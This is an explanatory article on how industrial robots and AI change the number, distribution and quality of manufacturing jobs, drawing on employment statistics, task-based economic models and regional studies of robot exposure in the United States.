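# How AI and robots affect the number, distribution and quality of manufacturing jobs

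## Factory jobs, industrial robots and AI: the background

Industrial robots and artificial intelligence (AI) take over tasks that factory workers did, lower costs so that factories can sell and hire more, and create new kinds of work. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm or similar device that moves objects or tools along several axes. Carmakers began using them in the 1960s and 1970s, and most of what economists know about automation and factory work comes from studying these robots. Industrial AI is software that learns from data and helps make physical goods, for example by inspecting parts, predicting breakdowns, planning production or guiding robots. It reached most factories much later, so researchers have had less time to study it. The debate over both technologies is about how many factory jobs remain, who holds them and what they are like.

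### What counts as a factory job

Official statistics classify jobs by workplace, regardless of what each person does there. *Manufacturing*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines the sector as establishments that turn materials, substances or components into new products by mechanical, physical or chemical means. Most of these are plants with power-driven machines, but the definition also includes bakeries that sell bread where they bake it. An accountant on a car plant's payroll therefore counts as a manufacturing employee, while a welder sent to the same plant by a temporary-help agency counts under professional and business services, where the Bureau places such agencies.

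In April 2026 the Bureau counted 12.6 million manufacturing employees. About seven in ten of them, 8.8 million, were production and non-supervisory workers, the group that most arguments about factory automation concern. In 2025 this group included about 1.07 million team assemblers, 383,000 inspectors, testers and sorters, and 241,000 machinists. Broadly, robot arms compete with the assemblers, camera systems with the inspectors, and computer-controlled machine tools with the machinists, so a single figure for "factory jobs" can combine workers with quite different exposure to automation.

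### Headcounts in the United States, Germany and China

American manufacturing employment grew for four decades, with setbacks in recessions, to a peak of 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Excluding the Second World War, its share of all nonfarm jobs peaked much earlier, at 32% in May 1953. Factories cut jobs in each of the five recessions between 1979 and 2019, and employment never fully recovered from any of them.

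The decline was very uneven. In July 2000 factories still employed 17.3 million people, only 2.2 million fewer than at the peak two decades earlier. By December 2009 they employed 11.5 million, a loss of 5.8 million jobs in less than ten years, 2.3 million of them in 2008 and 2009. Employment then recovered slowly, reaching 12.8 million by June 2019.

US manufacturing employment was 12.7 million in November 2026, the latest official figure, according to *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a digest of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release on the finance blog Wolf Street. That is 104,000 more than a year earlier and a little above the recent low of 12.58 million in December 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *All Employees, Manufacturing*, 2026). Wolf Street links the rise to strong orders from the AI infrastructure boom. If that is right, demand for AI hardware was adding factory jobs in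 2026, whatever effect the use of AI inside plants was having. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn is sceptical that there is a recovery. A rival series from the payroll company ADP is essentially flat, and even the official data show very little recovery among production workers.

Germany depends more heavily on its factories. Manufacturing had 6.5 million employees covered by social insurance in December 2025, almost a fifth of all such employees but 177,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to an employment agency release in Mittelstand Cafe's *Beschäftigung im Verarbeitenden Gewerbe um 177.000 gesunken* (2026). German industry lost 496,000 of these jobs, or 7.1%, between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, while services gained more than 2.2 million, according to figures from the ifo economic research institute in EconoTimes' *Germany's Industry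 Shed 496,000 Social Security-Covered Jobs* (2026). The German statistics office, which uses a narrower count, recorded 5.29 million manufacturing employees at the end of June 2026, 144,100 fewer than a year earlier (trend.at, 2026). The car industry accounted for 42,300 of that loss and had its smallest workforce since 2005.

China's factories have around 2 million robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and 166 robots for every 10,000 workers, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). Together, these figures imply roughly 120 million factory workers, more than nine times the American total. This is a rough estimate, since the robot count is rounded, and it doesn't show whether the workforce is growing or shrinking.

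### The machines and the software

People often use "automation" for all of the following, though they differ in how they work and in whose tasks they can do.

| Technology | How it works | A factory task |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled (CNC) machine tool | A program steers a tool that cuts, drills or shapes material | Milling a metal valve body |
| Industrial robot | A reprogrammable arm moves objects or tools along several axes | Gluing a windscreen into a car frame |
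| Collaborative robot | An arm with limits on its force and speed works beside people, often without a safety fence | Driving screws while a worker fits the next part |
| Predictive software | A model trained on sensor readings estimates when equipment will fail | Flagging a worn bearing before a press stops |
| Machine vision | Cameras and software measure or classify what passes in front of them | Finding scratches on a painted panel |
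| Generative AI | A model trained on large amounts of text, images or code produces more of the same | Drafting repair instructions for a technician |
| AI-guided robot | Trained software interprets camera and sensor data and sets the robot's movements | Picking mixed parts out of a bin |

The CNC machine tool is the oldest of these technologies in wide use. *Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) traces the first one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which built it in 1952 under an Air Force contract for helicopter parts. Japanese firms developed the first tools for wide commercial use in the late 1960s, and the machines spread around the world in the 1980s and 1990s. Industrial robots also date from the 1950s, but they have moved well beyond car plants into electronics, food processing and other industries only since the 1990s. CNC tools mostly make parts,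 while robots mostly weld, move, paint and assemble them.

That division of labour matters for workers because CNC tools mainly automate the work of skilled machinists, along with that of the less skilled people who set up machines, while robots tend to automate lower-skilled jobs in assembly, welding and packaging. In the United Kingdom, Baksy and colleagues found CNC tools in nearly 56% of manufacturing plants in 2023 and robots in only 6%, but the plants with robots employed more than a quarter of the workers in the survey. Studies of robots therefore mostly cover large plants and leave out much of factory automation.

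A conventional robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, and it usually needs each part to arrive in the same position. Trained software can handle more variation. It can also make a robot cheaper to set up, which matters for small firms that change products often. Some machine vision systems still run on fixed rules, and many collaborative robots involve no AI at all, so a machine's label is a poor guide to whether it learns from data. The robot industry expects robots and AI to be combined further. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists humanoid robots and AI that lets robots work independently in complex surroundings.

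Generative AI mostly affects different workers than robots do. In Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*, the researcher Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, points out that it affects cognitive work at a computer rather than manual labour. In a factory, it therefore affects planners, engineers and perhaps maintenance technicians before assemblers. Evidence about older robots should apply best to AI-guided robots, which do the same kind of physical work, and least to generative AI.

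### How many robots there are

The usual source for robot numbers is the International Federation of Robotics, which brings together robot makers and national robot associations. Following the international standard, the federation (2026) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that users can program in three or more axes. This definition excludes single-purpose machines and standalone software.

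The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, a rise of 11%. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The United States installed almost 38,500 and overtook Japan, which installed about 36,200. South Korea followed with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

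The order changes when robots are counted relative to the workforce. According to The Robot Report, South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers, Germany 449 and Japan 446. China's 166 is low for the country with by far the most robots. None of these figures separates robots guided by AI from robots that repeat a fixed program, so they don't show how fast AI is entering factories.

### Three outcomes and three claims

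The number of factory jobs can be counted for a plant, a region or a country. Their distribution covers which regions, occupations and age groups gain or lose jobs and income, and how a firm divides its earnings between wages and profits. Job quality covers pay, security, safety, health, pace of work, use of skills, control over one's tasks and prospects of promotion. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A plant might keep all its staff but speed up the production line, or cut a third of them and pay the rest more.

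Some aspects of job quality are easy to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average pay for American production workers in manufacturing at $30.10 an hour in April 2026, median pay for team assemblers at $22.19 an hour in 2025, and recorded injuries and illnesses at 2.7 per 100 full-time workers in 2024. It has no comparable figure for how much control assemblers have over the order of their daily tasks.

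The claim that machines displace workers comes most often from trade unions, from journalists and from economists who have found job losses where robots are common. Quartz, for instance, treats the fall in American factory jobs from 19.6 million to 11.5 million as the closest historical precedent for what AI may do to office workers.

Governments and training bodies tend to say that workers can retrain, which can mean either keeping a factory job or leaving manufacturing. A press operator may stay in the factory by learning to program the robot that now loads the press, or may train for work in another sector. Project QUEST, one of the American schemes that Quartz cites as a success, trained people for jobs in health care.

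Robot makers and many employers argue that automation improves the work people do. *The Impact of Robots* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics, says that "Robots substitute labor but not jobs" because machines take over dirty, dull and dangerous tasks while people move to oversight and problem-solving. The federation represents companies that sell robots, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It says automation added more than 10 million jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010, but this is a net figure for the whole economy and could have risen even if factory workers became worse off. The paper also acknowledges that demand for low-skilled workers falls in sectors such as car manufacturing, and that companies must retrain staff to benefit from automation.

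All three claims can be true of the same plant at once. A robot might replace one welder, the firm might retrain another to run it, and a technician might get a better job maintaining it.

### Why a falling headcount does not identify the cause

Suppose a factory employs 100 people. Robots take over the work of ten, but the factory's lower prices bring in orders that require fifteen more workers, so headcount rises to 105. Another factory, with no robots, loses its main customer and lays off twenty people. Someone who saw only the two headcounts could miss the work robots took over at the first factory and wrongly blame automation for the layoffs at the second.

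National totals also can't be used to separate the effect of robots from that of other causes. American factory employment fell fastest in the 2000s, when robots were spreading, but that decade also brought a surge of imports and a deep recession. Wolf Street cites both automation and the move of production to countries with cheaper labour as causes of the long decline. Reclassification also lowers the total. If a plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaning jobs no longer count as manufacturing, even though the same people do the same work.

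Recent changes in robot installations do not closely match changes in employment either. German manufacturers installed 8% fewer robots in 2025 than the year before and still cut 177,000 insured jobs. American manufacturers installed 12% more, and their headcount began to rise slightly soon afterwards. These two national trends are weak evidence about the effect of robots, and they do not rule out job losses, because machines installed in earlier years are still working and firms may adjust their staff slowly.

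Comparing output with employment gives only limited evidence of automation. German industrial revenue rose 4.6% in a year while employment fell 2.6%, according to an analysis by the accounting firm EY reported in EconoTimes' *German Industry Revenue Rises 4.6% As Employment Falls 140,200* (2026). Automation could explain this, but revenue also rises with prices, and a firm can sell more with fewer staff by buying components that it used to make. Early estimates of physical output are also uncertain. Chinn (2026), in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*, notes that an annual revision cut the growth of American factory production since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%.

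A net figure also hides how many people are hired and how many leave. In April 2026, total employment in American manufacturing barely changed, but manufacturers hired about 310,000 people and about 308,000 left or lost their jobs, according to the Bureau's preliminary figures. The total doesn't show whether those workers found similar work, or at what pay.

Researchers estimate what would have happened without the machines by making comparisons. Some compare regions with more and fewer robots, which captures jobs lost at nearby competitors and suppliers. Others compare factories that automate with similar ones that do not. This measures the machines' direct effect more closely, but an automating plant may grow at the expense of a rival across the country. Researchers also use records that follow individual workers to see what happened to those who left. Because individual studies disagree,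 researchers pool their results to check whether the disagreement reflects real differences or selective publication. They also study China, Mexico and other industrialising countries to test whether findings from rich countries apply there.

The evidence on AI is newer and consists of data on plants that use it and a few experiments that randomly assign the technology or the training. Injury records and worker surveys cover job quality, which headcounts don't measure. Employer surveys and reports from particular car plants are the most up to date, but they are usually the weakest evidence on cause because they record what managers and unions say about a change without comparing the plant with a similar one.

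## How automation can cut, create or change factory jobs in theory

In older models of economic growth, technology has little scope to harm workers. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technical progress makes every worker more productive, wages rise in step, and labour keeps a constant share of income. The review *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) notes that the constant share follows from the model's assumptions and does not fit the fall in labour's share across advanced economies since the 1980s. Economists who study robots therefore mostly use task models, in which a machine can take over tasks that workers used to do, so workers can end up worse off even while output grows.

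### Production as a list of tasks

Much of the research on robots uses a framework for technology in general that the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They adapted it to industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020).

Making a car door takes pressing, welding, painting, moving and inspecting. The robot version of the model assumes that production needs such tasks in fixed proportions, so better painting cannot make up for missing welds. Robots could do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. For each task that a robot could do, the firm compares the cost of a robot with the cost of a worker and picks the cheaper. Automation in this model means that robots become able to do a task that only people could do before.

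By this definition, much technical progress in factories is not automation. A welding robot that works faster than the last one takes no additional tasks from workers. In the model, that kind of improvement always raises wages and employment, as does investment in ordinary machinery. Industrial AI can be either kind of progress. Software that lets a robot pick mixed parts out of a bin automates a task that workers did, while software that speeds up an existing paint robot does not.

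When the line moves, the *displacement effect* lowers the demand for labour, because each unit of output now needs fewer workers. The *productivity effect* raises it: costs fall, the product gets cheaper, customers buy more, and the plant needs people for all the tasks that robots still can't do. The *new-task effect* also raises it, if technology creates work in which people do better than machines. For small changes the sum is simple:

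% change in jobs ≈ −d + (e × c) + n

Here d is the percentage of labour per unit that machines take over, n is the percentage of labour per unit that new tasks add, and c is the percentage fall in price. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

The formal version in *Robots and Jobs* leaves out new tasks and separates sales growth that comes from the whole economy getting richer from growth that comes from buyers switching to the industry whose prices fell. A plant manager would see both as extra orders, and the formula above combines them.

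### A plant with 100 workers

Suppose a plant employs 100 people and each unit of its product costs 100 to make, of which 50 is labour. Robots take over a fifth of the labour per unit. That saves 10 in wages, but the robots cost 6, so the unit cost falls to 96. If the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers and wages do not change, employment becomes

100 × 0.8 × 0.96^(−e)

The 0.8 is the displacement effect, and the last term is the growth in sales.

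If only one firm installs the robots, it can undercut its rivals and win their customers, so e might be 7. Sales then rise by a third, and the plant ends up with about 106 workers. If every firm in the industry installs the same robots, none gains a price advantage, and sales grow only as far as buyers want more of the product at a lower price. At e = 1, the plant sells about 4% more and keeps about 83 workers. The number of jobs stays the same when e is about 5.5.

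This is why a manager and a labour economist can disagree in good faith about the same robots. The manager sees that the plant hired workers, while the economist also sees that some of those jobs came at the expense of jobs at other plants. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found such losses at competing firms in France.

The price of the robots matters as much as the elasticity. In the table, the share of labour displaced stays at a fifth and only the price of the robots changes.

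| Robot cost per unit | Unit cost | Jobs at e = 1 | Jobs at e = 5 | Jobs at e = 7 | Break-even e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | none |
| 7 | 97 | 82 | 93 | 99 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 96 | 83 | 98 | 106 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 91 | 88 | 128 | 155 | 2.4 |

Robots that cost as much as the workers they replace are the worst case for employment. Twenty jobs go, the price stays where it was, and no extra orders arrive at any elasticity. Robots that cost only 1 per unit displace exactly as many workers per unit, but they cut the price by 9%, and the break-even elasticity falls to about 2.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo's name for the low-savings case is "so-so" automation. For a given set of tasks, then, workers have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from a brilliant one. (The comfort is limited, since a brilliant machine will probably take over more tasks.)

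At e = 1, employment falls however little the robots cost. Even free robots would leave only 89 workers, because labour is half of the plant's costs and using a fifth less of it can lower the price by at most 10%. This result also assumes that the firm passes its savings on to customers. If it keeps them as profit, the price stays the same and employment falls to 80 whatever the robots cost.

Realistic values sit near the unfavourable end of the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, based on industry evidence, that robots do a task for about 30% less than workers would, which matches the row where robots cost 7. They set the elasticity between the products of different industries at 1, and the elasticity between versions of a product from different local areas at 5. With their numbers, an elasticity between industries below roughly 4.5 is enough for displacement to shrink employment in the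 automating industry relative to others, and their assumed value of 1 is well below that.

That elasticity is taken from other studies, though, and it depends on how broadly an industry is defined. Buyers switch much more readily between two makes of pump than between pumps and carpets. The theory therefore gives a fairly firm prediction for broad industries but hardly any for a single plant.

In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of income in the industry that automates, whatever the elasticity and even if the industry hires more workers. In the example, labour's share of the unit cost falls from 50% to 42% after the robots arrive.

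### Where new tasks come from

At e = 1, the example plant employs about 17 fewer workers than it did at the start. Rehiring 17 people at the old wage would add about 8 to the unit cost, twice what the robots saved. New tasks could replace the lost jobs if they bring in or save enough money to cover their cost, for instance by making a product that customers value more or by cutting waste elsewhere. Looking after the robots doesn't count as a new task here, because its cost is already included in the 6 that the plant pays for them.

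Some of the new work also appears outside the factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite evidence that about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists, called integrators, who install, program and maintain it. The factory's headcount doesn't include the integrators' technicians.

Over several decades, new tasks create many jobs. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which reports research by David Autor and three colleagues. They find that new work pays more than additional jobs in existing occupations because it requires expertise that few people yet have. Most displaced workers would therefore probably need training before they could do it. The 18% figure covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show how much of the new work is in factories or whether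 the people who do it are the ones whom machines displaced.

### Why automation once added factory jobs

American factories kept adding workers for more than a century as they automated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) attributes both this long rise in employment and its later fall to changes in the elasticity of demand.

Bessen's model is simpler than the task model. Labour is the only input, and competition keeps the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 1%, the price falls by 1%, sales rise by e%, and employment changes by (e − 1)%. Jobs therefore grow when e is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. This threshold is much lower than 5.5 because the technology is free and labour is the only cost. The example plant's break-even elasticity would also be exactly 1 if its robots were free and wages were its only cost.

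Elasticity changes because people have many uses for a product and value them differently. They will buy a first set of clothes even when cloth is very expensive, but they buy curtains only once it is cheap. At high prices, most uses are still unaffordable, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap enough for every use, a further cut hardly changes what anyone buys. Bessen shows that many common patterns of preferences give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. An industry whose productivity keeps rising will therefore add workers for decades and later shed them.

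Cotton fits this pattern well. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed just over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Imports account for part of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

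The simple model tracks employment in textiles, steel and cars reasonably well. It assumes that technology makes workers more productive rather than replacing them outright, because Bessen judges that technology rarely replaces a whole occupation. That assumption fits a nineteenth-century mill better than a plant where robots do most of the welding. Besides lowering prices, automation can raise sales by improving quality, customisation or delivery times, which may help a mature industry find new buyers.

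The history suggests that robots today are more likely to cut factory jobs in industries whose customers already have most of what they want. They could add jobs in plants that make something new and still expensive. In a companion article, *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into new industries that need other skills. The new jobs may also be far away, and a steelworker who loses a job gains little when a battery plant 500 miles away is hiring.

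### When automation upgrades a job and when it cheapens it

In the example plant, all labour is alike. Real jobs combine easy and difficult tasks, and which ones the machine takes over affects both pay and how many people can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025) model this in *Expertise*.

In one model, each task requires a certain level of expertise, and workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. They must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do, so the most difficult remaining task determines who qualifies. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones and produce more, and their pay rises because qualified people are scarce. If a machine takes over the difficult tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

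Taxi driving is the simplest example. Thompson told MIT Sloan that drivers once relied on deep knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation automated that expertise, which lowered pay and led to many more drivers.

Computers took over routine work in two clerical occupations but left different kinds of tasks in each. They took over mostly basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job, such as checking records and computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving.

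| Occupation in the United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson test the idea on 303 occupations, comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation lost and gained. They score expertise by the vocabulary of the descriptions, assuming that rare words tied to one field indicate specialised work. In occupations that lost their simpler tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to the average. The reverse happened in occupations that lost their expert tasks. Separately from this effect, occupations grew when their number of tasks rose and shrank when it fell.

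The description of the pattern is convincing, but the explanation for the fall in employment is less so. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to a shortage of qualified people. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that the remaining clerks became so productive that they could do all the bookkeeping firms needed. They exclude this from their model by assuming that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, but Bessen finds that this is false in mature industries. Rising pay fits a shortage of people better than a shortage of work, although average pay would also rise if the lowest-paid clerks left.

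Automation could make the same factory job more skilled or less skilled. A camera system that passes the obviously good parts leaves an inspector to judge the doubtful ones, while a better system that also settles the doubtful ones leaves someone to load the trays. Computer-controlled machine tools mainly take over the work of skilled machinists, which should devalue the job, but they also create programming work, which has the opposite effect if the machinist does it.

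In the expertise model, automating a job's simple tasks raises its pay partly because fewer people can do the work that remains. A plant's claim that automation improved its jobs may well be true, even though workers who could do only the simple tasks no longer work there. Training would let more of them qualify, but a larger supply of qualified people would also limit the rise in pay. Automating a job's expert tasks instead lowers its pay but opens it to people who couldn't have got it before.

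Pay may also depend on whether a worker helps to build the technology. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model AI as something that workers produce. As AI improves, total output grows, but pay falls for people whose work AI can do. Pay rises in line with output for people whose work AI can't do and who don't help to build it, and faster than output for those who do build it. The model assumes that everyone stays employed, so the only harm to workers is lower pay. In manufacturing, the largest gains may therefore go to engineers at a supplier of vision software rather than to anyone on the plant's payroll.

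### When machines take the beginners' tasks

People often learn difficult tasks by doing simple ones first. A machine that takes over the simple tasks may improve the job for experienced workers while making it harder for newcomers to learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) work out the consequences in *Immiserizing Automation*.

In their model, people work for two periods. They can choose a career in which they must do junior tasks first to qualify for better-paid senior tasks later, or they can do work that needs no experience and pays the same in both periods. If a machine can do the junior tasks for very slightly less than a junior worker costs, junior pay falls to match the machine. Since the saving is tiny and competition leaves firms with no profit, senior pay rises by as much as junior pay falls.

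Suppose junior pay falls from 30 to 28 and senior pay rises from 60 to 62. The career still pays 90 in total, but more of it comes later. To someone who values later income at half of present income, the career was worth 30 + 30 = 60 and is now worth 28 + 31 = 59. A few people who were nearly indifferent therefore choose the other kind of work. A generation later there are fewer experienced workers, and the economy produces less than it did before the machine existed. In the ordinary task model, by contrast, even so-so automation raises total output.

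Automating junior tasks raises output at first, because junior work becomes cheaper and the existing senior workers are still there. Those workers gain, since their pay rises and they finished their junior years before junior pay fell. In the long run, output falls as fewer people enter the career, unless the savings from automation are large enough to raise it. Automating senior tasks instead draws people into the career, because it brings earnings forward.

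Asriyan and colleagues estimate that robots can do 21% of the tasks in occupations that need little experience and 6% in those that need more. With cost savings of 30%, output in their model rises by 2.6% in the long run, compared with 3.5% if workers simply chose the career with the highest average pay. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on a high interest rate of 10% a year, which makes workers put less value on earnings late in their careers. The gap would be smaller if workers were patient and could borrow cheaply.

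They also test the mechanism on American industries, using census data from 1970 to 2020. Among industries with the same overall exposure to robots, those where the exposure fell more heavily on younger workers lost more jobs after 1980. A one-standard-deviation difference was associated with an extra fall in jobs of about 10%. Workforces in these industries also aged more, and pay rose more steeply over a career. These correlations fit the model, but something else may have hurt industries where young people did the routine manual work. The results are also weak evidence of how individual careers changed, which only records of individual workers can show.

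### What has to be measured

Theory alone can't determine whether automation raises or lowers employment. In the example plant, the effect depended on the elasticity of demand, the saving per task, how much of the saving reached customers and how many new tasks appeared, all of which economists have to estimate from data. The effect on pay depends on whether machines take over the simple tasks or the expert ones. That may well differ between a welding robot and an AI system that advises a maintenance technician, so estimates for one need not hold for the other. These models omit several aspects of job quality, such as the pace of work and the risk of injury.

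Most of the models also compare the economy before a change with the economy after everyone has adjusted. In reality, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, displaced workers go through spells of unemployment and lack the skills employers want, and wages do not adjust. A model can show employment back at its original level even if a welder spent two years out of work and then took a job in a warehouse.

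The gains and losses from automation also fall in different places. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model with trade between local areas, cheaper goods benefit buyers across the country, while workers' lost wages reduce spending at shops and services near the plant.

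## Comparisons of regions and industries with more and fewer robots

If workers near automated plants bear the losses while buyers everywhere benefit from cheaper goods, regions that adopted many robots should do worse than regions that adopted few. Economists have tested this in the United States and Europe, with conflicting results. One American study finds that a robot eliminates about six local jobs, a German study finds no net loss, and a later American study finds that a robot adds more than a dozen jobs.

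### Measuring a region's exposure to robots

Researchers have no count of the robots in each American town. The International Federation of Robotics publishes figures by country and industry, so economists estimate local *robot exposure* from the industries present in each region:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per 1,000 of its workers)

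The job shares and worker numbers date from the start of the period or earlier, so later job losses can't change the measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtract the robots an industry would have added just by growing, but this makes little difference.

Take two invented regions. Factories provide a fifth of the jobs in both, but only one of them makes many cars.

| Industry | Robots added per 1,000 workers | Share of jobs, car region | Contribution | Share of jobs, other region | Contribution |
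|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 80 | 10% | 8.0 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| Metal products | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Other manufacturing | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 17.5% | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 0 | 80% | 0.0 | 80% | 0.0 |
| **Exposure** | | | **8.7** | | **1.3** |

The car region's exposure is nearly seven times as high, and almost all of it comes from one industry. The figure is a prediction, because it assumes that car plants across the country added robots at the same rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms that install and program robots are more common in the American regions with high predicted exposure, which gives the prediction some support.

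Exposure to robots could still coincide with job losses for some other reason. Suppose American car workers win higher wages, and carmakers respond both by buying robots and by moving work abroad. A simple comparison would attribute all the lost jobs to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects robot adoption but should affect the outcome only through adoption. Their instrument is the growth of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Higher wages for American car workers can't explain why Swedish car plants buy robots, so growth in both places more likely reflects better machines. The instrument fails if some other shock, such as a slump in world demand, hits the same industry in all these countries at once.

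### Six jobs per robot in American commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. They combined robot figures for 19 industries with census data on jobs and pay from 1990 to 2007, ending in 2007 to exclude the recession that followed. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers in that time.

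Relative to other zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. At this rate, the share of people with a private-sector job in the invented example would fall by 2.9 percentage points more in the car region than in the other region.

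The estimated loss of six jobs per robot is more than one machine could take over directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people, and they attribute much of the remaining loss to lower local spending. About a third of the fall in employment was in manufacturing, and the rest was in businesses that serve local people, including builders, shops and personal services.

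The job losses were mainly among manual workers such as assemblers, welders, machinists and material handlers. Men lost more jobs than women, mostly in factories, while women's losses were larger outside manufacturing. Wages fell mainly for the lowest-paid third of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with master's degrees or doctorates.

About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, and the rest were unemployed. A region's unemployment rate therefore does not reflect most of the fall in employment. Some people probably moved away too, but the estimates of migration are imprecise.

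Two checks support the view that robots caused these losses. First, between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, employment and wages in the zones that later became highly exposed followed the same trends as elsewhere. Second, where industries invested heavily in computers and software, or in capital generally, employment and wages stayed the same or rose slightly. The second result fits the task model and is a reason not to apply the robot estimates to industrial AI that doesn't take over workers' tasks.

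### Why the national loss is smaller

A comparison between regions can't detect an effect that all of them share. Suppose robots make cars cheaper, and buyers across the country spend the savings on other things. If this raises employment by the same amount in Detroit and in Omaha, the employment gap between the two cities doesn't change, and neither does the estimated effect of robots. Profits from automation also spread widely. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wage income fell in zones more exposed to robots but other income didn't change significantly, probably because many of the firms' owners live elsewhere.

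They estimate these shared gains with their model of trade between regions. The gains offset about half of the local loss, so one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This amounts to 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 jobs lost to the robots added by 2007.

The local figure comes fairly directly from the data, but the national one depends on assumptions, such as the 30% saving per task. In effect, the model adds a shared gain of about 0.19 points of employment to every region. If the true gain were twice that, the country as a whole would have lost no jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that other reasonable assumptions give similar results, but they advise more caution about the national estimate than the local one.

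### Detroit and other exposed places

The American losses were concentrated in a small part of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many areas. It rose by two to five in parts of Kentucky, Tennessee, Missouri, Virginia and several other states, and by five to ten in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. Seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan, including Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw. Two are in Ohio, and the tenth is Wilmington, Delaware.

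Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots, gained about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. The estimates imply that this lowered employment in Pittsburgh by about 0.4 percentage points relative to Omaha. Detroit's exposure exceeded that of West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers, which implies a difference of about 3.5 points. House prices and rents also fell in exposed zones.

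### Robots and Chinese imports

Chinese imports also closed many American factories in these years, and careless researchers could attribute those losses to robots. But the two shocks mostly hit different industries. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to face a smaller rise in Chinese imports (a correlation of −0.39). Makers of cars, plastics and metal products added many robots, while textile, furniture and printing companies added few.

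When Acemoglu and Restrepo account for each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs, their estimate of the effect of robots hardly changes. They also find that Chinese imports lowered employment in the average zone by about one percentage point in this period, roughly two and a half times as much as robots did.

Failing to adjust for declining industries would make robots look less harmful. Textile and paper towns had low exposure to robots but lost many jobs for other reasons, so car towns, which had high exposure, look better in comparison than they should. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of robots' effect on employment is about 30% smaller without this adjustment.

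### How much depends on cars

The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between American zones. In a breakdown of the estimate by industry, the car industry has between 50% and 90% of the weight, depending on the version. The comparison of 722 places is therefore largely between places that make cars and places that don't. Anything else that hurt American car towns in those years could distort the result.

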